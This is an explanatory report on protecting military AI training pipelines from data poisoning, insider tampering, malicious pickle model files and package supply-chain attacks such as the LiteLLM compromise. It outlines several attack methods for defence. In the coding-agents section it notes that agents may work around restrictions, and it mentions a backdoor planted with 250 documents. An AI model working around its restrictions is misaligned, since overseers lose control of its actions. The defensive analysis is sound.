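Suppose a team wants to add 10,000 open-source photographs of tanks to a secret training set. The photographs are unclassified (S = 0) and nobody has checked them (I = 0). The training program runs at the secret level (S = 2) and produces a model that soldiers will rely on (I = 2).

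Bell–LaPadula: 2 ≥ 0 is true, so the program may read the photographs

Biba: 0 ≥ 2 is false, so it may not

Files and programs need an integrity label separate from their classification. The secrecy rules allow public photographs into a secret network because this leaks no secrets, but moving the photographs there doesn't make them more trustworthy. If the classification S were also used as the integrity level I, a program p could read a file f only when S(p) ≥ S(f), to satisfy the secrecy rule, and S(f) ≥ S(p), to satisfy the integrity rule. Both would need the same classification, so a secret program could never read a public photograph.

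Strict use of Biba's rules would keep out all unchecked public images, but the TNO researchers consider working without them very slow and sometimes impossible. One alternative is for a trusted reviewer to check where the images came from, relabel them, and then raise their integrity level. Another, which Biba also proposed, is to lower the level of any program that reads them, so that the resulting model is marked "unchecked". Lowering the level is more honest but hard to work with, because one unchecked image among a million good recordings would downgrade the model, and soon nearly every model would be marked. Most teams will need a reviewer, and the integrity level will be only as reliable as that reviewer's checks.

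### One-way links and cross-domain gateways

A one-way link, or data diode, can carry the photographs into the secret network. It is typically a fibre-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. Malware that gets in can't send secrets out by the same route.

The link doesn't protect integrity, because it carries data in the direction that Biba's rules forbid. It also makes transfers less reliable. The receiver can't request a lost packet again, so the sender has to transmit extra copies or error-correcting data, and the receiver needs a signed manifest to detect missing data.

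A cross-domain solution also inspects the data passing through it. For a delivery of labelled images, its filters might check that each file is an image, isn't too large and contains no known malware. They can also check that the label table has only the expected columns and permitted values. Some gateways rebuild each image from its pixels and discard the rest of the file, including any malicious code hidden there. Rebuilding might also blur a very faint backdoor trigger, but a visible patch would survive. When data leaves a secret network, filters can search for classification markings and forbidden words, and a person may have to approve the release.

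Consider one row of a label table:

clip 3107, car, annotator 22, 14 November 2026

Suppose the clip labelled "car" is of a truck. The row has the right number of fields, the clip and annotator exist, the date is possible, and "car" is one of the six permitted labels. These checks cover only the row's form, so it passes. To reject it, the gateway would need to recognise trucks by sound, which is what the team is trying to train the model to do.

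Counting the labels can help a little. Dahme's clips include about 260 trucks, and if trucks arrive at random, the total should typically vary by about 16. A loss of 48 would stand out if someone knew how many to expect. But if the clips arrive in 48 deliveries of 200, each delivery contains five or six trucks on average, and the attacker needs to remove only one from each, which would look like chance variation.

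US commanders want to use some data before anyone has checked it thoroughly. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports a plan for this from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). A corps commander could accept risky data within their own area. The data would have to go through a security appliance before it spread to the rest of SIPRNet, the US military's secret-level network, because Stanton will not let a commander's "dirty data" in.

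This is close to Biba's idea. A unit could train a model for its own drones on fresh recordings, but those recordings would be kept out of the shared training set until someone had reviewed them. However, Stanton was talking about cyber risk in general, and an appliance that looks for malware would not detect that a truck had been labelled "car".

### People and programs with legitimate access

Labelling contractors need to edit thousands of labels, so the army can't lock them out. It can give every annotator a personal account that expires with the contract, because a shared company login makes the log almost useless. It can also have annotators work remotely on its own servers, where it controls the files, permissions and logs. If a contractor instead takes a copy away and sends back a finished label file, the army can only inspect the result. An attacker who takes over the firm's computers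 may control the work of both its annotators and its reviewers, even if the firm has a valid security certificate. The reviewer for rare classes should therefore work for a different organisation.

The army can also hide clips with known answers in each batch. If 5 per cent of the trucks are hidden tests, someone who relabels 48 trucks at random has about a 91 per cent chance of changing at least one test (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). One wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so after a failed test the army should check that person's other labels more closely.

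Administrators may be able to bypass the gateway by opening the database directly, restoring an old backup or granting themselves a new role. DoD's list of zero trust activities requires components to move administrators onto privileged access management software, which typically lends out powerful credentials for a limited time and records what people do with them. DoD allows exceptions for applications that don't work with this software, but aims to eventually move or retire them. A training team should find out whether its label database is an exception.

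Service accounts let programs act without a person present. Because nobody is there to enter a PIN when a backup program runs overnight, engineers often leave its password in a script, where anyone who can read the script can take it. A short-lived key tied to one machine is safer. A training job needs permission to read one frozen version of the dataset and write to one checkpoint folder, but not to edit labels.

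AI coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer, raise the same problem but work faster. They need narrow permissions because a model may work around a restriction instead of stopping, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes. If an agent uses the developer's login, it can do everything the developer can, and the log won't show which of them made a change. An agent should have its own account, a copy of the code and some sample data. It shouldn't be able to edit real labels, start a training run on the real dataset or approve its own work, and a person should review its code before anyone uses it.

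### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance fired an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, the company confirmed the dismissal and said the intern worked in its advertising technology team. It said its commercial services and large language models were unaffected.

ByteDance confirmed the story only in October, after posts about it had spread widely on Chinese social media, as Fortune (2024) reported. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* describes rumours that more than 8,000 graphics processors had been disrupted and tens of millions of dollars lost. ByteDance called such claims exaggerated, and the BBC reports that it specifically denied damage of more than $10 million.

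ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's allegation that the intern tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to the South China Morning Post, so the motive and details remain ByteDance's allegations.

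If that account is right, the intern changed the code, so signing the dataset would not have helped. Gan and Ghodsi say the attack was possible because nobody verified the files, but verification would have stopped it only if the intern lacked permission to change and sign them. Requiring a second person to approve each code change would have been a better defence.

### Detecting insiders through logs

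DoD's guide recommends monitoring accounts for atypical use. An annotator who searches for every truck, edits nothing else and works at three in the morning should attract attention. But there is little public evidence that this monitoring catches insiders quickly. ByteDance says the tampering took place over two months and that it dismissed the person responsible in the third. In the Cloud One breach, the Air Force found the intruders only during a later upgrade. Either organisation may have had evidence in its logs that nobody looked at.

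Much of the research uses artificial logs, because employers rarely publish real ones. In one popular set from Carnegie Mellon University, 70 of 1,000 imaginary employees are malicious, which is a far higher share than most workplaces are likely to have. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of malicious employees and 1 per cent of honest ones:

70 insiders in 1,000: 63 correct alerts and about 9 false ones

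1 insider in 1,000: about 1 correct alert and 10 false ones

The same detector is right 87 per cent of the time in the first workforce and about 8 per cent of the time in the second. If it raises new false alarms every day, its users will soon stop reading its alerts. A narrower alert, such as one based on the count of label changes by class, should produce fewer false alarms, but it will catch only tricks that somebody anticipated.

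### Zero trust and the DoD's deadline

Older networks often trust anyone who has got past the outer firewall. Under zero trust, organisations verify everything that tries to access their systems, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency. The gateway that handled the label edit would check requests from inside the base as strictly as those from outside. Engineers would also divide the network into small segments, so an intruder who got in through a printer couldn't connect to the label store.

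This makes access much harder for outsiders, including those with a stolen password. It does little to stop a dishonest annotator, who has an approved card and laptop and is working on an assigned batch.

DoD's 2022 strategy identified 152 zero trust activities. According to the US Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*, the department expects to complete 91 of them, its "target level", in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September. By February 2025, DoD had completed 14 per cent of the target-level activities across its 58 components, and the zero trust office's chief of staff said it was not "anywhere close to being done". Three months later, the DoD Inspector General (2025) was still recommending that components update and submit their plans.

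The 14 per cent figure is now almost two years old, and DoD has probably made a lot of progress since. But on 9 November 2026, less than eleven months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity and access system. DISA calls that system "the critical first layer" of zero trust (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The Army has built an AI tool that works out a system's zero trust status from its existing security tests (US Army, *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*). The tool should speed up the assessments, but somebody still has to install whatever is missing.

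The 2027 deadline also covers only part of the training pipeline. It applies to unclassified and secret IT systems, with a more advanced level due in 2032, according to slides by Resnick (2025), a senior adviser in the zero trust office. The provisional dates for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, are 2030 and 2033. The slides list weapon systems and internet-connected devices for later expansion. In December 2025, Resnick expected to publish a strategy for systems beyond ordinary IT around March 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). DoD could therefore meet its 2027 deadline without applying zero trust to a roadside camera that collects the training data. DoD's AI guide explicitly does not cover how zero trust should work with AI systems.

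After the breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) concluded that zero trust needs continual maintenance and has no end state. The breach could put a vast amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). The worry for a training team is that an attacker with enough power over a platform's control plane might be able to rewrite the access rules instead of bypassing them.

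Honest mistakes can have the same result. DoD's guide lists improper configuration as a separate threat because a wrong setting can let someone alter data, deliberately or by accident. Stanton similarly argued that a command can't run a system as complex as zero trust unless its staff are trained.

### The cost of delay in wartime

Swanson (2024) argues in *The Calculus of Caution* that every security measure adds expense and time, and that the Army should use the fewest that reduce risk to a reasonable level. Swanson, then a senior Army official for data and software, described a framework with three layers. Tools that could do little harm get basic protection, and models that "cannot be compromised" get the strongest. A model for recognising targets belongs in the top layer, but a unit may need to update it within days.

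Suppose an enemy starts covering its launchers with a new kind of netting and the current model stops recognising them. A drone unit collects 2,000 new clips. Labelling them a second time as a check, at 30 seconds each, takes nearly 17 hours of work, or just over two hours for eight people. Approving the training run takes a few minutes if an approver is available, but could take all night if the only approver has gone home. A rota of approvers may therefore save more time than skipping the second labelling.

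Skipping the second reading would save about two hours but could leave false labels in a dataset that engineers reuse for years. A model that arrives a week late, though, is no use to a crew facing the launcher today. A sensible compromise is an emergency permission that expires after a day or two, with full logging and a later review. Only the unit that asked for the model would receive it, its commander would accept the risk, and the previous model would stay ready in case the new one performs badly. The new clips would stay out of the shared training set until a second person had labelled them.

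## Writing and importing code safely

Even if two people have checked every label, the program that loads the labels can pass the wrong ones to the model. Hashes and access rules on the dataset won't reveal this, because the dataset hasn't changed. A training team writes only a small part of the code it runs. The rest comes from public libraries, and each library can usually do anything the training program has permission to do.

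### How two swapped numbers defeat a signed dataset

Models work with numbers, so a loading script has to turn each label into a class number. Suppose a team has three classes, and the approved script contains this line:

classes = {"car": 0, "truck": 1, "launcher": 2}

An attacker changes it to:

classes = {"car": 0, "truck": 2, "launcher": 1}

The script checks the dataset's signature, confirms that the root matches and starts training. The model learns to answer 1 for a launcher and 2 for a truck. The drone's own list of names still has 1 as "truck" and 2 as "launcher", so it reports each as the other.

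Testing may not expose the swap. If the test program uses the same altered line, it also labels each launcher 1 and marks that answer as correct.

| Where the answers go | Trucks right | Launchers right |
|---|---|---|
| Test program with the altered line | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Test program with its own approved line | at most 4 of 40 | at most 1 of 10 |
| Drone | at most 4 of 40 | at most 1 of 10 |

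A colleague who reviewed the change would probably notice it, since it alters two digits in one line, but it would be easier to miss in an update that renumbered thirty classes. The same fault can happen by accident. Some loading programs number classes alphabetically, so adding "bus" to the dataset raises the number of every class after it by one.

The most reliable test takes minutes and consists of playing a few recordings of known vehicles through the software exactly as the drone will run it, then checking the names that appear on the screen. A person outside the training team should choose and store the recordings, so that whoever alters the script can't also alter the test. The team can also put the class list in the signed manifest and have both the script and the drone read it from there.

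### Preprocessing steps and file parsers

Most training programs shrink photographs before the model sees them. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 400 × 400 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction:

1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

The model receives only 1 per cent of the original pixels. An attacker who knows which ones can alter them so that the small image shows a truck, while the full-size image still looks like a tank with faint speckling. An annotator who opens the full-size image labels it "tank" in good faith. Averaging each block of 100 pixels makes this attack much harder, because every pixel then affects the result. Annotators could also look at the small image.

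Someone who can edit the code can corrupt the training data without changing the stored files. For example, a new filter could remove the low notes of a truck's engine from every clip, and the stored recordings would still match their hashes. The team can guard against this by saving the processed versions of twenty fixed recordings and comparing them with the new output after every code change. Harmless library updates sometimes change the last few decimal places, so the test has to tolerate tiny differences, and a patient attacker might make changes small enough to pass it.

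A parser is code that reads a particular file format, and two parsers can read the same file differently. For example, uv, a popular installer for Python software, unpacked some ZIP archives differently from many installers that use Python's own ZIP code. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, began rejecting archives built to exploit this difference, and it has no evidence that anyone exploited it there. Training clips often travel in ZIP archives too. A security scanner could unpack harmless clips from an archive while the training program unpacked different ones, even though both computed the same hash for the archive. A team can avoid this by unpacking each archive once and hashing the files that come out.

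A parser can also contain a bug that lets a crafted photograph take over the program that opens it. It is safest to open outside files for the first time in a separate process with no network access and permission to write to only one folder.

### Model files that run commands

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. One kind of instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it. In an honest file these functions build arrays of weights. A malicious file might contain these steps:

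1. Fetch "system", a function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. Supply a line of text, such as a command to download a program.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Rebuild the weights as usual.

A command hidden in a model file runs with the permissions of the engineer who loads the file, so it may be able to change labels or other checkpoints. The model still loads and works normally, so the engineer has no reason to suspect anything. In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found packages on PyPI that posed as tools from Alibaba and hid malicious code in PyTorch model files.

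Scanners look for dangerous function names in pickle files, but an attacker can often reach the same function by a less obvious route. PyTorch has a stricter loading mode that permits only a short list of functions, and version 2.6 made this the default in early 2025. Earlier versions had a flaw that let a crafted file run commands even in the stricter mode. This flaw matters for military systems because old software can stay in use there for years.

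Safetensors, a file format from the AI company Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. Before copying the numbers, the loader checks that the positions make sense. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 array of four-byte numbers has to take up exactly 4,000,000 bytes.

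The safetensors format prevents the code execution that pickle allows, though a bug in the loader could still let an attacker run code, and some models come with separate Python files that can run anything. Converting a pickle file to safetensors normally means loading it once, so a team should do that on an isolated machine. The conversion also preserves any backdoor that the model learned in training.

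### Imported models with unknown training data

Many teams start from an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights but usually doesn't publish the training data. A hash can show that the team has the file the developer released, but not what data the model was trained on. Someone who downloaded only the weights of Souly and colleagues' largest model would not see the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in it.

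DoD's *Play* on designing AI-augmented toolchains, a guide for its software teams, rates self-hosted models as transparent and fully auditable. A team can log every use of a model it hosts and stop the model from changing, but nobody can read the training data from the weights, so "transparent" is too strong. The guide also recommends data cards, which describe the datasets behind a model, but the card for an imported model mostly contains the developer's own account.

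A better recommendation in the same guide is to freeze the model's version and test any update before using it. This stops a supplier from replacing a tested model without the team noticing. A team can also run models from two unrelated developers on the same recordings and check where they disagree, since the two are unlikely to share a backdoor. This comparison can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger appears in the recordings. Where a team has a choice, it makes sense to use an imported model to propose labels that people check, and to use signed data to train the model that picks out targets.

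### From an exposed key to a training server

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use many language models through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. The second attack is one of the best documented because the company published a detailed account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

On 27 May an employee accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's code. The attacker used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

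The attacker then tried to make the release program fetch LiteLLM from a malicious source, but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but earlier that week the company had started letting any two engineers approve a release to speed up bug fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

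The official pipeline published the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00, blocked it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the last container images (ready-to-run bundles of the software) by 14:20. It was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI and 2 hours 40 minutes as a container image.

Suppose a training server's setup script runs at noon that day and installs LiteLLM without specifying a version. The installer downloads the newest version from PyPI over an encrypted link and checks that the file matches the hash PyPI lists. Nothing looks wrong, because PyPI itself is offering that file. According to Microsoft's analysis, as described in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. On this server, it would therefore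 run at the start of the next training job, with that job's permissions.

The malware collected passwords and access keys. Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. This fits a common crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the package. The same access could have let the attacker alter a class list or a checkpoint, but neither source describes anyone doing that.

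### Other compromised machine-learning packages

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly version, a daily test release, needed a package of the same name, which the project kept on its own server. Installers chose the attacker's package because PyPI took precedence, as Sophos explains. PyTorch told anyone who had installed the Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December to remove it, and said the stable version was unaffected. The malicious program ran only when code explicitly imported triton, according to a post in the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*.

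Ultralytics, whose package provides versions of the YOLO detector, suffered two waves of attacks in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first compromised the project's automated build process and then its upload token. The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about eight, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) found that the malware used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. On a training server, that would mainly waste processor time.

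Most of the 2026 attackers wanted credentials.

| Package and month | Time on PyPI | How the attacker published it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | A matching name on the public index | Ran a malicious program |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | 1 to 12 hours for the first three versions | The project's build process, then a stolen token | Mined cryptocurrency |
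| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | A stolen token | Stole credentials |
| Lightning, April 2026 | Hours | Outside the project's build process | Stole credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 h 43 min | The official pipeline, with stolen tokens | Stole credentials |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Not reported | Probably a compromised publisher account | Stole credentials |

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers got the upload token by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised packages. Willison's *25th March 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier count of 46,996, which was based on the assumption that the packages had been available for only 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the service and published later. Both figures include repeated downloads by automated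 systems, so the number of victims is smaller.

Lightning is the case closest to military model training, because engineers use it to organise training runs. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-508* tells users of the two affected versions to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild their machines from a known clean state. Users who ran an affected version on a training server should also check every model the server produced while that version was installed.

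The November attack involved Microsoft's Agent Framework. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) found that the malware also requested fresh access tokens from Microsoft's cloud and from GitHub. Short-lived tokens give little protection if a thief can use them immediately. Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that the attackers released both malicious versions within about half an hour.

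### What each safeguard would have stopped

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including the packages that those packages need. The installer rejects anything else. A server with a lock file from the previous week would have ignored every malicious release in the table. The hash would have been especially useful against the false torchtriton, which had the right name but different contents. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only versions, not hashes. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. Willison reports that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version enough to exclude the malicious releases.

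A lock file does not protect someone who updates it while a malicious release is available, because it then records the malicious file's hash as approved. PyPI therefore recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any package less than three days old. A three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid the LiteLLM, Lightning and Ultralytics attacks, but it would not have protected everyone who installed the false torchtriton. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a quick way to approve an urgent one.

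A private mirror is an organisation's own store of approved packages. If the training server can install only from the mirror, an attacker can't get a package installed by giving it a matching name on PyPI. But a mirror that automatically copies every new release would have copied the malware. Classified networks need some kind of mirror anyway, and their isolation would have prevented most of these thefts, since the malware had to send the passwords somewhere. Isolation would do much less against sabotage, because malware that swaps two class numbers doesn't need to contact its author.

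Static analysis means examining code without running it. A scanner can flag a package that adds commands to Python's startup, or one that hides a web address in encoded text, as the Agent Framework malware did. It can also flag every place where a program loads a pickle file. It cannot detect that code gives 2 a meaning other than "launcher" unless someone writes a rule for that. The Trivy compromise shows that a scanner needs the same protection as any other imported program.

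Independent review stopped the October attacker's first attempt on LiteLLM's release program. The review requirement later failed only because one stolen token could switch it off. A military project should therefore require a second person to approve changes to the approval rules themselves. At least one approver should use a physical device, as LiteLLM did until that week.

Reviewing a package's public source code doesn't help if the published package contains different code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that in March, the LiteLLM package on PyPI contained malicious code that wasn't in the GitHub source. Costa reports in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the malicious Lightning versions had no matching GitHub release and were built on a different machine from the genuine ones.

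Reproducible builds reveal this kind of difference. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. An organisation can then build the package itself and compare its hash with that of the published package. This would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM and Lightning packages, if the organisation had started from the genuine source. It can't expose malicious code in the source itself. Making builds reproducible also takes work, because dates, file order and compiler versions can all change the result. A team that can't do this for hundreds of packages could start with those that handle the data or the weights.

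An isolated build runs on a fresh machine that has only the approved source code and tools, with no network access or stored passwords. Malware that gets into one build can't fetch more code or remain for the next build. An attacker who controls the list of approved sources can still defeat this protection, which is roughly what happened at LiteLLM in October.

Projects that publish packages can also replace long-lived upload tokens with trusted publishing, in which the build service gets a new short-lived token for each release. This removes the kind of stolen upload token that the March attackers used, but it does not stop an attacker from using the project's release pipeline, although *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes it as eliminating the attack route entirely. PyPI reports that LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, and in October the attacker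 used LiteLLM's own release pipeline.

### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. It doesn't block anything, but it helps a command find components later discovered to be malicious. If someone announces that LiteLLM 1.107.0 is malicious, a command with accurate SBOMs can find in minutes which of its 500 servers contain it. Otherwise, engineers have to inspect every machine, and the attacker in October began using stolen accounts within hours.

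A model's component list also needs to include the starting weights, the dataset root, the training code's version and the class list. With these, a team that learns of a backdoor in an open-weight model can find every model it built on that one. DoD wants each AI model's security evidence to include a software bill of materials (SBOM), and in its guide it also asks for code reviews and integrity checks on models.

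DoW's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, which covers industry's replies to the department's questions, reports that companies were overwhelmingly willing to provide SBOMs. They also complained that there is no standard way to prove that they follow secure development practices. Two suppliers could therefore send equally long SBOMs backed by very different checks.

### NIST's guidance on secure development

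NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, sets out practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. It covers in general terms most of the measures above, such as controlling who can change code, checking outside components and keeping records of each release. It describes the results a developer should achieve and leaves the choice of tools to them, which makes the framework easy to adopt but compliance hard to audit.

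SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adds practices for AI, such as protecting model weights from unauthorised changes and confirming the integrity of training data before using it. It formally covers only generative AI and large general-purpose models, but most of its advice also fits a small vehicle classifier well.

DoD's July 2025 AI guide refers to version 1.1 of the main framework and tells teams to consult SP 800-218A "as appropriate". In December 2025, NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 with more on delivering updates securely and reliably. LiteLLM's October release illustrates why updates need this attention.

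### The Pentagon's rules on AI-written code

The department, which also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), put new software rules into effect on 8 September 2026. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires SBOMs and a verifiable record of how each piece of software was built. For outside components, staff must consider whether the developer signs releases and supports reproducible builds, but they don't have to reject a component that lacks either.

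The instruction encourages the use of AI to write software, but treats the resulting code as "unverified input". Its main conditions are:

- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes.
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- AI-written code goes through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code, including a check for logical errors.
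- Staff may enter non-public code or documents only into approved AI services on the department's own systems.
- Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets that they use to generate or test software.

In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) interprets the first condition to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

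Whether the rules would catch the swapped class numbers depends on how a team classifies its loading script. If an AI agent makes the change and the team classifies the script as safety-critical, a person has to approve it. If the team treats the script as routine data handling, an automated review might be enough. Teams that build target-recognition models should classify all their data-loading code as safety-critical and limit what coding agents can change.

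The instruction also excludes software that the department funds as research or prototypes, until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A target-recognition model may well begin as a prototype, and by the time the rules apply, the engineers may have trained it with packages that nobody recorded. They can't produce a build record for a training run two years after it happened, so a cautious team would keep the records from the first day.

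AI-written code also makes component lists harder to complete. DoD's *Play* on AI agents and workflows notes that code from an agent has a different provenance from human-written code. It cites a draft instruction that introduced an AI bill of materials to record models and training data. The record described in the September instruction covers the AI that helped write the software, so a team still needs a separate list for the model it is training.

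In a 2021 experiment, Hammond Pearce and colleagues had an early version of GitHub's Copilot write 1,689 programs and found security flaws in about 40 per cent. They had chosen tasks that invite such flaws, and current models are far more capable, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate for a team's code today. The experiment also measured familiar security flaws, which don't include errors such as a swapped class number that could train a model to confuse trucks with launchers.

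The amount of code an agent writes may matter more than its average quality. If the agent changes 2,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour, reviewing a day's changes takes nearly seven hours. Reviewers under that pressure will start to skim. They can keep up better if the agent makes small, separate changes and automated tests run first, which leaves them time to read the few lines that touch labels, preprocessing or weights.

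Coding models also sometimes generate the names of packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a name that models often generate can publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI and wait for someone to install it. A private mirror blocks this attack, because the package was never on the approved list.

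## Securing the machines that train models and the models they produce

Reviewing code and signing data give little protection if an intruder controls the machine that runs the training job. The intruder can let every check pass and then change the labels in the machine's memory, or replace the finished checkpoint before anyone signs it. Engineers' workstations, training servers and the computers on drones and sensors all need protection, but they are exposed in different ways.

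### Workstations

Workstations are usually the easiest machines to break into because engineers use them to read email, browse the web and install software. Administrators can remove some of the openings by switching off unused services, stopping programs from starting automatically from a USB stick, and withholding administrator rights for everyday work. The US Department of Defense publishes checklists of secure settings, called the Security Technical Implementation Guides, and tells AI teams to apply the ones that fit their systems. It also warns that its scanning tools for AI don't yet replace the ordinary ones that search machines for known flaws.

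Patching closes known flaws, but it can also change a model. A new graphics driver or maths library may round numbers slightly differently, and the differences can add up over thousands of training steps. This gives engineers a reason to delay patching. DoD tells teams to retest a model after administrators fix the system it runs on. A team with two identical servers can patch one, run the same short training job on both and compare the results before patching the other.

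An allow-list blocks every program whose hash or publisher isn't on it. This stops most malware that arrives by email. It works less well for machine learning, because the approved program is often Python, which can run any script. Engineers write and run new scripts all day, so their workstations can't block new scripts. It is better to keep the real labels and signing keys off workstations, and to let training servers run only scripts that have passed code review.

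### Training servers

A training server does the same few jobs every day, so its rules can be much stricter than those for a machine with more varied uses. Engineers can run each job in a container so that every run starts from the same approved program and library versions. They can also use the container to restrict which files the job can access and to block internet access. Containers on one machine share the core of the operating system, called the kernel, so a kernel flaw can let malicious code escape. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. Rebuilding the virtual machine after each run also removes any malware inside it.

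Network separation limits what an intruder elsewhere in the organisation can reach. A training server may need to connect only to the dataset store, the checkpoint store and a log server, and a firewall can block everything else. This also makes monitoring easier. An office network has thousands of new connections a day, but the training server has so few that a single unexpected one is worth investigating.

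The logs should cover the training run as well as the machine. If a run stops and resumes from a checkpoint whose hash differs from the one recorded when it was saved, someone may have swapped the weights. DoD allows officials to accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document and justify the decision. Accepting that risk would be a mistake for a training server, where the log may be the only evidence of a change that lasted ten minutes.

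### Getting data and updates across an air gap

An air-gapped server has no network connection to the outside. DoD mentions air-gapping as an option for training environments, although the concern it gives is the effect on high-performance computing resources, not tampering. The server still needs new recordings and security patches, and someone has to take the finished model out. People usually carry these on discs or drives, or send them through a one-way link. A careful transfer by hand might go like this:

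1. A download machine outside fetches the update and checks the supplier's signature.
2. An engineer copies it to a new disc with a signed manifest.
3. A separate scanning station, which has no connection to either side, checks the disc for malware.
4. A second person inside verifies the manifest and copies the files to the private mirror.
5. A test server runs the update for a day or two before the training servers install it.
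6. The disc stays inside until someone destroys it.

The scanning station matters because the disc can carry malware. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, could spread by USB stick to computers with no internet connection. An air gap also doesn't stop false labels, because they arrive on the same disc as the correct ones.

The other drawback of isolation is delay. The 900 terabytes of Ukrainian drone footage would fill 45 drives of 20 terabytes each. At 250 megabytes per second, each drive takes 22 hours to fill and another 22 to read. Patches also arrive late. This is less dangerous on an isolated server than on a workstation, since an attacker has to reach the server before using the flaw, but if a patch takes six months to arrive, a malicious insider can exploit the flaw throughout that time.

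### Drones and sensors

A drone's computer is hard to patch because it may be switched off for weeks, and a 50-megabyte model takes over an hour to arrive at 100 kilobits per second. An allow-list works very well on a drone, though, because the computer runs a handful of programs that rarely change and doesn't need to accept new scripts. Engineers can also disable testing ports, make the system files read-only, and keep the previous version of the software in case an update fails.

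Together with secure boot, these measures make infection harder, but they can't keep out a determined enemy who has physical possession of the device.

Many teams retrain on recordings from the field, especially those that the current model was unsure about, so a captured or infected device can corrupt the next model. Malware on a drone can sign fake recordings with the drone's own key, leave out every clip that shows a launcher, or attach wrong labels that a busy annotator accepts.

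Because each record includes the sensor number, the team can remove everything a suspect device sent and retrain. It can also limit how much any device contributes, and the limit should apply to each class separately. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clips, 200 of them showing launchers, and one drone supplied 60 of the launcher clips. Those clips make up only 0.6 per cent of the dataset but 30 per cent of the launcher class, a larger share than the quarter of the trucks that Dahme relabelled.

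### Bad updates in federated learning

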